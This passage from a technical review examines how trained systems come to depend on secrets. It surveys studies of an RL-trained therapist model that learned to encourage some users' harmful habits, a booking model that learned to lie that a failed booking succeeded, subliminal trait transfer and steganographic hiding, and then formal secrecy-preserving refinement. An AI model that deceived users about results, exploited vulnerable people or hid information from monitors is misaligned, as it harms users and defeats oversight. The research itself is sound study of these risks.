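The evidence on how trained systems use hidden information comes from research on manipulation, model training and fairness, most of it unrelated to refinement. To compare the experiments, it helps to ask what each system was allowed to do, what the secret was, who could observe the result, whether each output was acceptable on its own, and whether training rewarded dependence on the secret. The web-browsing agents that Shahriar and colleagues tested are closest to the scheduling assistant, because every option completed the task and the agents still tended to pick the one that matched a private fact. The study measured the agents' behavior but doesn't identify what in their training produced it.

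### Users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users with problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. Another language model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the therapist model, and repeated this with new conversations.

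Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to a therapist who encouraged their habit. The others preferred sound advice, so a policy could earn the highest ratings overall only by treating the two groups differently. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

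In these conversations, the model could read a note about the user's character, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the therapist. In a follow-up experiment, the groups differed only in their favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that a description like "gullible" may make the model more careful at first, so that it tries fewer harmful replies.

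In another version of the experiment, both groups began the conversation identically, and the model could tell users apart only by their responses. After training, 75 percent of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 percent with other users. If the two groups are the same size, knowing whether a conversation was harmful gives about 0.23 bits of information about the user's group. In a version with very faint clues, the model had trouble telling users apart after one message but not after two.

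These experiments strongly support premise 3, that the policy can depend on a secret. They support the conclusion about permitted behavior less strongly, because encouraging a gambling addiction breaks any reasonable specification for a therapist. Other language models, acting as judges, could recognize the harmful therapy replies individually, but a developer who looked only at standard test scores would have missed them. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. This is probably because the benchmarks don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behavior.

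The judges had more trouble with a setting where the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered conversations flagged by a judge out of the training data, the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking. A remark that casts doubt on a trip can be acceptable, so a filter that reads one conversation at a time has little basis for flagging it.

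The booking experiment shows why noninterference should apply only to facts that should be kept from the user. An assistant that reports success whether or not the booking failed reveals nothing about the failure, so it satisfies noninterference if the failure is treated as a secret. But the user needs to know about the failure, so it shouldn't be treated as one. The experiment doesn't show that the model's behavior depended on the failure, since the tool never worked during training.

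When Williams and colleagues had the therapist model write out its reasoning, it almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user. Skaf and colleagues (June 2025) and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, found that penalizing a model's visible reasoning can change the reasoning it shows more than its behavior.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic. Training on conversations of up to 10 steps didn't produce significantly more harm than training on one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same environments, found that safety training increased harm in some environments and reduced it in others, depending on their design.

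### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning* in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. In subliminal learning, one language model passes a trait on to another through data that have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
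2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. The specification for the teacher's answers allows any three-digit numbers, and the filter removes every answer that doesn't meet it. The secret is the teacher's preference, and the observer is the student or the person who trains it. Nobody rewarded the teacher for letting its preference affect the numbers.

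Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied how numbers can carry a preference. They recorded how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. In small Pythia models, the artificial sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, so much of the information was in the frequencies, which no single answer could reveal. In OLMo models, the artificial sequences produced only 5 to 36 percent of the effect, and earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers sharply reduced it. Order and context probably matter more in those models.

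Cloud and colleagues explained why the student can pick up the preference with a theoretical result that assumes the two models start from the same parameters. A simplified calculation gives the idea. Suppose training has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount d from that common starting point. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in parameters changes the model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its parameters move by

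Δ = η JᵀJ d

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

d · Δ = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about. If d was a small gradient step toward preferring cats, the student's step will also increase its preference for cats or leave it unchanged. This isn't guaranteed for a student with a different starting point, because most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to cats.

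The early evidence fit this account. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between OLMo and Qwen in either direction, and found no transfer. Qwen students named cats 2.0 percent of the time before training on an OLMo teacher's numbers and 1.2 percent after. OLMo students with a Qwen teacher went from 1.5 to 1.7 percent.

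Tang and colleagues ran a much larger search and found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. For each pairing, they trained many students with different settings and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from models without the induced preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
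|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the last two rows contain far more successes than chance would produce, but the typical effect is small. Starting parameters mattered less in OLMo. Models that shared them but had learned from different text did no better than models that shared neither, perhaps because long training had moved them too far apart for the calculation to apply.

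The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When the test began with the same standard introduction as the training examples, the fine-tuned model named wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers, compared with 8.9 percent before training. Without the introduction, it named wolves in about 13 percent. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, and none when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

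Students don't always acquire the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may become more likely to name a related trait instead, such as another color from the same cluster. An observer of the student might then learn only roughly what the teacher preferred.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a student model can also learn from numbers a rule about when to behave differently. They trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. After learning from number sequences without names or French, the student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names or no names. It did so on 20.2 percent of prompts with female names that the teacher had never seen in training. An answer in either language may be good, so a reviewer who read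 the student's answers one at a time might not notice the rule.

For this result, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens (words or parts of words) at each position, which contain more information than the chosen numbers alone. Learning from probabilities made a large difference in another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. They taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained students on the teacher's responses to unrelated prompts. The predictions of a student that learned from the probabilities explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. Those of a student that learned only from the chosen words explained none, although it learned the correct answer format.

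### A precedent in image translation

CycleGAN (2017) learns to translate between two kinds of images, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched examples. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards realistic maps and reconstructions G(F(x)) that closely match x. These two aims conflict because a street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

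Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that F produced realistic maps from which G could restore the photographs. F hid the missing details in each map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people can hardly see, and G used the pattern to reconstruct the photograph. Any realistic map was permitted, and each one looked normal to a person. The photograph's details were the hidden information, and G was the observer that could recover it. In this case training rewarded the map's dependence on those details, because a more informative map led to a better reconstruction. Nobody needed to keep the photographs secret, but the same training would work on images that someone wanted to protect. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, credits Chu and colleagues with the idea that CycleGAN can be seen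 as a way to encode hidden information, and describes a later method that deliberately uses it this way.

### Changing one sentence about a customer

Audits can measure how much existing models' choices depend on hidden information without retraining them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 language models as customer service assistants. In one scenario, an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The researchers first asked each model for its choice 20 times and kept only scenarios in which it clearly preferred one option. They then gave the model instructions, hidden from the customer, to promote the other option.

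The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option, to decide immediately or to stop asking others for advice. With e for the share of exploitative replies, the targeting effect is

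τ = (e_goal,vulnerable − e_none,vulnerable) − (e_goal,control − e_none,control)

The effect is how much more the hidden goal increases exploitation of the vulnerable customer than of the control. In nine open-source models, it was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 points for emotional distress. Of all 15 models, 14 promoted the hidden goal and 12 exploited distress or money worries to do so.

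Having nobody to talk to had no effect on exploitation in the open-source models, and customers who said they didn't understand the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they did. When the instructions also told the assistant to hide its goal, the effect of distress in these models fell to a statistically insignificant 0.4 points, while the effect of money worries remained at 10.2 points. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1 percent of its replies, so any differences between customers were small.

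GPT-5.4-mini followed the hidden goal in 31.3 percent of replies, but its targeting effect for money worries was −6.7 points. In one reply, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. This advice helps the customer, but it still depends on the customer's situation, so it would fail a strict noninterference test. Even a targeting effect of zero doesn't establish noninterference. An assistant could use "money is tight" and "money is no problem" as sales arguments equally often, and its replies would still reveal which one the customer had said.

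Whether a reply was acceptable often depended on the message it answered. A classifier trained to separate exploitative promotion from ordinary sales talk was right 79 percent of the time when it saw only the reply and 83 percent when it also saw the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62 percent. Jiang and colleagues then replaced the key sentence in each message with its opposite and had the judge models label the pairs again. In 4,226 cases, the judges labeled the same reply exploitative with one message and acceptable with the other. A classifier that saw the message got 96 percent of these right, while no classifier could do better than chance from the reply alone.

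The operator's goal is a secret too, and the audit measured how well an outsider could detect it. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish replies from assistants with an openly stated sales goal from promotional replies that models gave with no goal. The classifiers scored 94.9 percent on new replies of the same kind, on a scale where guessing scores 50 percent and perfect separation scores 100. When the instructions told the assistant to hide its goal, the score fell to 61 percent for open-source models and 53 percent for commercial ones. But a classifier trained on replies with hidden goals scored 95.5 percent on such replies, so they still contained information that the earlier classifiers hadn't learned to detect. An audit may therefore find no leak only because its observer is weak.

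A paired audit can also find a dependence that isn't there. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of a model that changes its answer to a medical question when the patient's gender changes, but also when someone rephrases the question harmlessly, so the model may only be sensitive to wording. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one personal or social detail to a medical case and checks whether the model's urgency rating changes. The audit turns off random variation, so any change must come from the added phrase, but the cause could be the presence of an extra phrase rather than what it says. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by using a similar sentence on the same subject in both messages of a pair. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) does something similar by varying only the age, gender or nationality in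 otherwise identical requests for advice.

### Which routes the experiments support

| Experiment | Secret | Observer | Each output acceptable alone? | Did training reward the dependence? | Route supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Whether the user is gameable | The user, or a developer who reads test scores | Not in therapy | Yes | Using the secret pays; correlates |
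| Cloud and colleagues | The teacher's trait | The student | Yes | No | Secrets in training data |
| Chu and colleagues | Details of a photograph | The second network | Yes | Yes | A receiver that learns the code |
| Jiang and colleagues | The customer's situation | An auditor | Often unclear | Unknown | None identified |
| Shahriar and colleagues | A private fact | The second website | Yes | Unknown | None identified |

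The best-supported explanation for how a policy's choices come to depend on a secret is that using the secret earns reward. The favorite-color experiment and the identical openings also show that a policy can access the secret through something correlated with it. Subliminal learning is direct evidence that a secret in the training data can affect a model's later behavior, since the student's favorite animal reveals something about the teacher that generated its data.

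The evidence that a receiver can learn the code is narrower. CycleGAN's networks learned together, with a reward that required them to pass on the information. None of these experiments shows two assistants developing a code from a small accidental difference in how they treat clients.

There is no direct evidence on whether trained systems use secrets to choose between equally rewarded actions. Subliminal learning comes closest, because the teacher's numbers depended on its preference even though all the numbers were equally acceptable and nobody rewarded that dependence. However, the preference came from an instruction or from earlier training. A direct test would give a system several equally rewarded actions and access to an irrelevant secret, repeat the training many times, and measure how often the system's choices came to depend on the secret.

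## Specifications that survive any narrowing

A developer who can't control how training settles the open choices can still protect a secret by choosing a subset-closed secrecy requirement and a specification that meets it. Computer scientists have described a large family of such requirements, and operating-system researchers have used one to prove that real systems don't leak secrets.

### Violations that a finite test can show

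A *safety property* is a trace property that rules out some bad event, such as writing to the network after reading a file. Any violation shows up after a finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea from single runs to whole systems. They imagine someone who watches a system and can restart it at any time, and who therefore collects a finite set M of unfinished runs. Write M ≤ T if every unfinished run in M is the beginning of some run of the system T. A requirement H is *hypersafety* if

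for every T ∉ H there is a finite M ≤ T such that no T′ with M ≤ T′ is in H

In words, every system that violates H can produce a finite amount of evidence that no acceptable system could produce.

It follows that hypersafety requirements are subset-closed. Suppose removing runs from a system T leaves a smaller system that violates H. The smaller system can produce some conclusive evidence M. All of its runs are also runs of T, so T can produce M too, which means T already violated H. Some subset-closed requirements are not hypersafety requirements. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is subset-closed, like all trace properties, but no finite record can show that an answer will never come.

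Observational determinism is hypersafety because two unfinished runs can refute it, if they look the same to the observer at the start and different later. This also lets tools check it by running two copies of a system side by side. In the scheduling example, an auditor has refuted it for good after seeing one morning offer and one afternoon offer from the same visible starting point. The two offers don't prove a leak, since the fair coin also produces both.

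Generalized noninterference is at the opposite extreme. Clarkson and Schneider show that any finite set of unfinished runs is compatible with it, because adding more runs can always supply a missing combination. An auditor who has seen only 00 and 11 may suspect the telltale policy, but 01 and 10 might still occur.

### Determinism from the observer's side

Roscoe and colleagues based their 1994 definition of security on determinism and showed that refinement preserves it. Lowe's *Semantic models for information flow* (2004) states Roscoe's version in CSP, a notation that describes a process by the events it can perform or refuse. A process is deterministic if the sequence of earlier events always determines whether it will perform or refuse a given event.

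Let H be the secret-holder's events and L the observer's. A *failure* of a process P is a pair (tr, X), which means that P can perform the sequence tr and then refuse every event in X. The observer's view of P is the process with the failures

{(tr \ H, X) : (tr, X ∩ L) ∈ failures(P)}

where tr \ H is the sequence tr without the secret-holder's events. P is secure if this view is deterministic.

The telltale assistant is deterministic in the everyday sense, because the same client always gets the same slot. But the supplier can't see whether the client is in treatment, and nothing it can see determines whether the assistant offers the morning or refuses to. The assistant is therefore insecure under the definition.

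The refinement paradox can't arise for a process that passes this test. Refinement can only remove behavior, and in CSP refusing an event counts as behavior. If the observer's view is deterministic, the process never refuses an event that it could have performed. A refinement that stopped performing the event would have to refuse it, which would add behavior, so the observer's view can't be narrowed.

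Lowe's examples show that Roscoe's definition catches a leak that an older definition misses, but can also reject a secure system. In one example, an event may or may not be available to the observer, whether or not the secret-holder has acted. The older definition accepts this process because the observer faces the same possibilities in both cases. But a programmer could make the event always available in one case and never in the other, which would reveal whether the secret-holder had acted, so Roscoe's definition is right to reject the process. It also rejects a system made of two parts that never communicate, one for the secret-holder and one that freely chooses between two visible events. Lowe considers that system secure if it is built as two separate parts, because the secret-holder then can't influence the choice.

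### How the seL4 proof handled open choices

The largest practical test of this approach involved seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. It can divide a computer into partitions that share a processor, but data may pass between them only through approved channels.

In *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (2012), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues defined a form of noninterference for operating system kernels and proved that refinement preserves it. Its central condition is that if two states look the same to a partition and the same action occurs in both, the results must also look the same to that partition, apart from permitted flows of information. The two states can be identical, so no partition may be able to tell apart two possible results of one action in one state. This rules out all visible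 nondeterminism. Murray and colleagues accepted this restriction because an open choice in a specification could stand for a confidential source of information that some implementation uses.

By then they had proved confidentiality for 98 percent of the functions in seL4's specification, in under 15 person-months. The remaining functions contained open choices, and the specification was too abstract to show whether those choices depended on confidential data.

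In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues describe how they finished the proof. The specification had left open several choices that the kernel made using data from its own memory and that programs could see. The researchers treated each one as a possible leak, rewrote the specification to state how the kernel made the choice, and proved again that the kernel met the revised specification. They left other choices open, such as how the kernel assigns certain internal identifiers, because programs never see the result.

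Making the specification more deterministic took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. This still saved work, since the researchers estimate that a proof directly about the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code would have taken more than 25 person-years. The proof doesn't cover fine-grained timing, so information might still leak to a partition through how long an operation takes.

The code needed hardly any changes apart from a new scheduler. The kernel already made its choices in a definite way, and most of the extra work went into writing down what it did. A neural network has no readable code from which to copy such rules, so a developer would have to invent them and then make the network follow them.

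The new scheduler gives each partition a fixed turn of fixed length, so the choice of which partition runs next depends only on a timetable that all of them are allowed to know. If a partition has nothing to do during its turn, the processor sits idle even when other partitions have work waiting. A scheduler that skipped idle partitions would waste less time but would reveal which partitions were busy.

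### Concurrent systems

When several processors run at once, refinement can hide a leak in another way. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a message-sending routine that adds one to the receiver's counter before checking whether the sender has permission. If the sender lacks permission, the routine subtracts one. The finished operation then changes nothing, so it seems to match a specification in which a forbidden message has no effect. But a program on another processor can read the counter in between and learn about the attempt.

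Their method therefore matches individual steps. Each step of the implementation must either be invisible to every party or correspond to a particular step of the specification taken by the same party. They applied the method to a sealed-bid auction, in which bidders may learn about bids only through a designated publisher, and to message passing under ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. The proofs took three and four weeks.

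The method still excludes visible nondeterminism in the specification, so it can't prove the security of a program that prints "true" or "false" at random, even if the program ignores the secret. This restriction applies to the result of a given action, but the choice of which program acts next can still be nondeterministic, on the assumption that no secret influences it.

Sun and colleagues argue that the restriction does little harm in practice, because researchers have verified seL4, two other kernels and ARINC 653 systems under it. These projects show that useful software can satisfy the restriction, but all of it is low-level system software, whose users seldom care which of several equivalent results they get. The list also leaves out any projects that the restriction discouraged.

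Secrecy can make even this kind of software less useful. Under the original ARINC 653 rules, a sender received an error when the receiver's queue was full, and could infer whether the receiver had been collecting messages. Sun and colleagues removed this leak by letting the system discard messages without telling the sender. This drawback for the sender comes from forbidding the flow of information, and would exist under any method of proof.

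### What the scheduling assistant gives up

A deterministic specification can't leave open which slot to offer. It could require the earliest free slot, or use another rule that depends only on public facts, such as offering mornings on even dates and afternoons on odd ones.

Even offering "the earliest free slot" can violate observational determinism if the supplier isn't supposed to know anything about the clients' calendars, because two clients with different calendars may get different offers. The developer therefore has to treat the list of free slots as information that the client has agreed to release, and compare only clients with the same list, for whom the offer reveals nothing further.

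How much of the list it reveals depends on the rule. Suppose every client is free in the afternoon, and half are also free in the morning.

| Rule | What one offer reveals about whether the morning is free |
|---|---|
| Earliest free slot | 1 bit |
| Fair coin between free slots | 0.311 bits |
| Latest free slot | 0 bits |

If busy mornings usually mean medical treatment, "earliest" is a worse rule than the coin, even though only the coin is random. A developer who doesn't want to release the whole list has to consider which calendars are likely when choosing the rule.

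The assistant also loses the benefit of private information. In the earlier example, where a matching slot earned a bonus of 0.1, a fixed rule loses 0.05 per booking on average. The loss may be larger for preferences that the client never wrote down, which are a main reason for letting a system learn. The developer must also choose the rule without looking at the client's data, because a rule learned from past bookings can reveal a secret.

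### Sampled language models and public seeds

A language model normally assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a sampler picks one using random numbers. A computer usually generates these numbers from a starting value called a *seed*. The same model, prompt and seed produce the same output every time if the hardware performs the arithmetic identically.

Setting the sampler to choose the most probable token every time doesn't solve the privacy problem, because the most probable token may depend on the secret. Leaving the randomness in place violates observational determinism even if the probabilities ignore the secret. A developer can resolve this by treating the seed as a public input. The requirement then applies to runs with the same public facts and the same seed:

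f(s, x, u) = f(s′, x, u) for all secrets s and s′

Here f is the assistant, x is the set of public facts, and u is the seed. A fair coin meets this requirement if the assistant offers the morning for half of the seeds and the afternoon for the rest, whatever the secret is.

The seL4 proof contains a precedent in its treatment of timer interrupts. A kernel can't predict when these will arrive, so their timing could have been another source of visible nondeterminism. Murray and colleagues represent the interrupts as an endless list of values that exists from the start. They prove security for every possible list, and assume that all partitions may know when timer interrupts occur.

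Making the seed public is stricter than requiring equal probabilities. Suppose a simple sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and offers the morning if u is below the model's probability for the morning. Let p₁ be that probability for clients in treatment and p₀ the probability for others. If u lies between p₀ and p₁, anyone who knows u can infer the secret from the slot. Otherwise the slot reveals nothing. If clients are equally likely to be in treatment or not, an offer therefore reveals |p₁ − p₀| bits on average.

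| Policy | Seed hidden | Seed public |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Morning for 52 percent of clients in treatment, 48 percent of others | 0.001 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Nine in ten | 0.531 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Fair coin, with the result reversed for clients in treatment | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last policy works like a code with a random key. It is perfectly safe while the seed stays hidden, but anyone who finds the seed in a log or predicts it can learn the whole secret. A policy that passes with a public seed is also safe with a hidden one, as long as nobody chooses the seed with knowledge of the secret.

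That condition is easy to break by accident. If a system samples eight replies and a judge with access to the client's file picks the best, the judge in effect chooses among eight seeds, and its choice can carry up to three bits of information about the file. Deriving the seed from something like a request number prevents this, though a supplier who can predict the seed might keep sending requests until the preferred slot comes up.

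A language model that has the medical note in its prompt will almost never meet the requirement exactly. Suppose that changing the note would alter any given token for only one seed in a thousand, independently of the other tokens. A 300-token reply would then differ for 26 percent of seeds. A supplier who knew the model, the seed and the rest of the prompt could generate a reply with each version of the note and see which one matched the actual reply.

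The more practical design keeps the secret out of the final step. One component reads the private calendar and passes on only the list of free slots that the client agrees to release. A second component receives this list and the public seed, picks a slot and writes the message. Its output can depend on the medical note only through the list, no matter how training settled its remaining choices. Secrets in the training data need separate protection. The second component also can't tailor the message to the client's condition, even when the client would have wanted that.

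### Violations that no implementation has

Murray and Lowe object that a requirement can fail because of refinements nobody could build. This objection applies especially to systems with a few security-critical components and many others that the developer hasn't specified in detail. To be safe, the analyst assumes that the unspecified components may do anything. But a real system has only one version of each component, and two runs of the abstract system may require incompatible versions.

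Suppose the assistant always offers the first slot on a list from a separate calendar program. The specification lets that program list the slots in any order, but the program is told only which slots are free. In one run (11), the client is in treatment and the morning comes first. In another (00), the client isn't in treatment and the afternoon comes first. This pair looks just like the telltale policy and violates observational determinism. But the calendar program received the same information both times, so no version of it that always responds to the same information in the same way can produce both runs.

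Murray and Lowe weaken the requirement so that it ignores such pairs, and show how to adapt existing automated tests to the weaker version. The developer can then leave the order of the list unspecified and still check the assistant.

The exception doesn't help with an assistant that reads the medical note. Its inputs differ between the two runs, so a single policy can produce both. The same is true of the calendar program if it sees appointment titles as well as times, because a title such as "dialysis" would let it order the slots according to the client's condition.

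## Specifications that restrict how they may be narrowed

If a secrecy requirement must survive every narrowing, the developer has to settle the choice of slot in advance. Morgan instead leaves the choice open and changes the definition of refinement. In what Morgan calls *ignorance-preserving* refinement, an implementation may remove options only if the observer learns no more from it than from the specification.

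### The Shadow semantics

Morgan describes a program's state by a visible variable v, a hidden variable h and a set H, the *shadow* of h. H contains every value of h that an observer who knows the program can't rule out. In the scheduling example, h is 1 if the client is in treatment, and v is 1 if the assistant offers the morning. H starts as {0, 1}, because the supplier doesn't know whether the client is in treatment.

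Whenever an instruction gives v a value, H keeps only the values of h for which that instruction could have given v that value. Suppose the instruction is "choose v from {0, 1}" and v becomes 1. This could have happened with either value of h, so H is still {0, 1}. If the instruction is "set v to h" and v becomes 1, then h must be 1, and H shrinks to {1}.

| Program | Possible outcomes (v, h, H) |
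|---|---|
| Choose v from {0, 1} (the permissive specification) | Every combination of v and h, always with H = {0, 1} |
| Set v to 1 (always morning) | (1, 0, {0, 1}), (1, 1, {0, 1}) |
| Set v to h (telltale) | (0, 0, {0}), (1, 1, {1}) |
| Choose v from {h, 1} (half-telltale) | (0, 0, {0}), (1, 0, {0, 1}), (1, 1, {0, 1}) |

An implementation refines a specification if each of its outcomes has a counterpart in the specification with the same v, the same h and a shadow that is no larger:

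H_spec ⊆ H_imp

The telltale assistant fails this test because its outcome (1, 1, {1}) needs a counterpart with a shadow inside {1}, but the specification's only outcome with v = 1 and h = 1 has the shadow {0, 1}. The half-telltale assistant fails because an afternoon offer leaves only h = 0. The assistant that always offers the morning passes.

In the 2009 paper, Morgan explains why the test has to compare whole outcomes. Suppose one program secretly picks h from {0, 1} and sets v to h, while a second does the same but sets v to 1 − h. Taken separately, v, h and H have the same possible values in both programs. But if a later instruction adds h to v, the result is 0 or 2 in the first program and always 1 in the second. If the test treated the two as interchangeable, replacing one with the other could break a larger program that contained it.

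Under this definition, only steps that mention h need extra checking. Any ordinary refinement that mentions only visible variables remains valid, and so do general rearrangements of a program's structure.

To show that the definition isn't too strict to be useful, Morgan derives a known protocol from its specification. A waiter tells three cryptographers that someone has already paid for their meal. They want to know whether one of them or the National Security Agency paid, without revealing which cryptographer it was if one of them did. Each pair flips a coin that the third can't see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see differ, but reverses the answer if they paid. If an odd number announce a difference, one of them paid. The specification reveals whether a cryptographer paid, so the refinement guarantees only that the protocol reveals nothing more.

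A small change to the protocol can reveal who paid. Suppose each cryptographer counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, and announces one coin minus the other, plus 1 if they paid. The announcements still add up to the right answer, so ordinary refinement allows the change. But only a cryptographer who paid can announce 2, so ignorance-preserving refinement forbids the change.

*Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) applies the shadow to a public map of air traffic. If planes fly around secret critical areas, anyone who watches the map can work out where those areas are. In the repaired design, the map shows each plane on its planned course and stores the detour in a hidden variable. The shadow then no longer shrinks, but the map shows the wrong position for planes on a detour.

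### What the chooser sees and what the observer remembers

Morgan still assumes that a "demon" settles open choices in the worst available way, but this demon can't see hidden variables. It may pick the morning for any reason except the client's treatment. Refinement under Alvim's restrictions on schedulers also preserves the observer's ignorance.

The 2009 paper compares Morgan's observer to someone with a debugger who can pause the program between instructions and see the next instruction and every visible variable. It therefore matters whether a choice is written as one instruction or two. "Choose v from {h, 1 − h}" reveals nothing about h, because it is a single step and either value of v is possible whatever h is. But if the program has separate instructions "set v to h" and "set v to 1 − h" and executes one of them, the observer sees which one and can work out h. The same thing happened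 to the assistant that flipped a fair coin and reversed the result for clients in treatment, whose offers revealed nothing until someone learned the seed.

Overwriting a leak doesn't undo it. Suppose a program sets v to h and then sets v to 0. The final value of v says nothing about h, but H still contains only one value. Morgan justifies this with a short argument:

1. Add a third instruction, "choose v from {0, 1}". It overwrites the 0, so the program is equivalent to "set v to h; choose v from {0, 1}".
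2. Refine the last instruction to "do nothing". This is valid because v already has one of the allowed values.
3. The remaining program is "set v to h", which reveals h. Since ignorance-preserving refinement can't introduce a leak, the original program must already have had one.

An assistant that offers a telltale slot and then changes every appointment to noon has therefore still revealed the treatment.

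The shadow tracks the current value of h, so a program that reveals h and then replaces it with a new value counts as secure. A developer can protect the original value by having the program work on a hidden copy and leave the original unchanged.

### Other definitions of secure refinement

Mantel's refinement operators correct a proposed change instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The designer must first prove that the original system is secure. The proof groups together states that look the same to the observer. It shows that secret events never move the system to another group, and that if a visible event is possible in one state, it is possible in every state in that group and leads to states that also look alike. The designer then lists which events to remove from which states.

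A strict operator removes every event on the list and removes each listed visible event from the rest of its group too. A lenient operator removes a visible event only if it is listed for the whole group. Mantel proves that both preserve secrecy, so the designer doesn't need a new proof after each change. In the earlier rule, event B may happen only after event A or the secret event. The strict operator makes B wait for A in every case, while the lenient one lets B happen first.

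If a designer asks for the telltale assistant, the list removes afternoons for clients in treatment and mornings for everyone else. The lenient operator then removes nothing. The strict operator removes both slots for all clients, so the assistant keeps the secret but is useless because it never offers an appointment. Mantel's results don't rule this out, because they preserve safety properties but not requirements that something eventually happen.

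Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, let the developer list the facts to protect. For every run of the implementation, the specification must have a run that looks the same to the observer and reveals at least as much about those facts. If the specification already leaks a fact, the implementation may leak it too. In their example, two programs for the game Battleship correctly answer whether a square contains a ship. One stores the board as a grid and the other as lists of occupied squares. The list program takes fewer internal steps when a row is empty, so an opponent who can count the steps learns about squares nobody asked about.

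Alur and colleagues prove that an implementation is secure by showing that the specification allows all of the implementation's visible behavior, and that the implementation can imitate every step of the specification. The second condition keeps the alternative explanations for each observation available. Together, the two conditions imply that both systems have the same visible behavior. The method therefore can't certify the assistant that always offers mornings, even though that assistant satisfies the definition. Alur and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

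*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) studies data structures that several threads use at once. In its example, one thread puts 0 on a stack, another puts 1 on top of it, and each then removes a value. A third thread later reads a secret bit. If each removal is a single step, no scheduler can ensure that the first thread's value always equals the secret. But in one published stack, a removal first records where the top is and later searches downward from there. A scheduler can pause both removals between these two steps, wait until the secret bit is read, and then decide which thread gets the 1.

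*Strong observational refinement* forbids this. It considers deterministic schedulers, which settle all of the data structure's open choices. For every such scheduler for the implementation, there must be one for the specification that leads to exactly the same set of observations, whatever program uses the data structure. Attiya and Enea prove that this preserves every hyperproperty that holds under all deterministic schedulers, and that it is equivalent to a *forward simulation*, in which each step of the implementation corresponds to steps of the specification that don't depend on what happens later.

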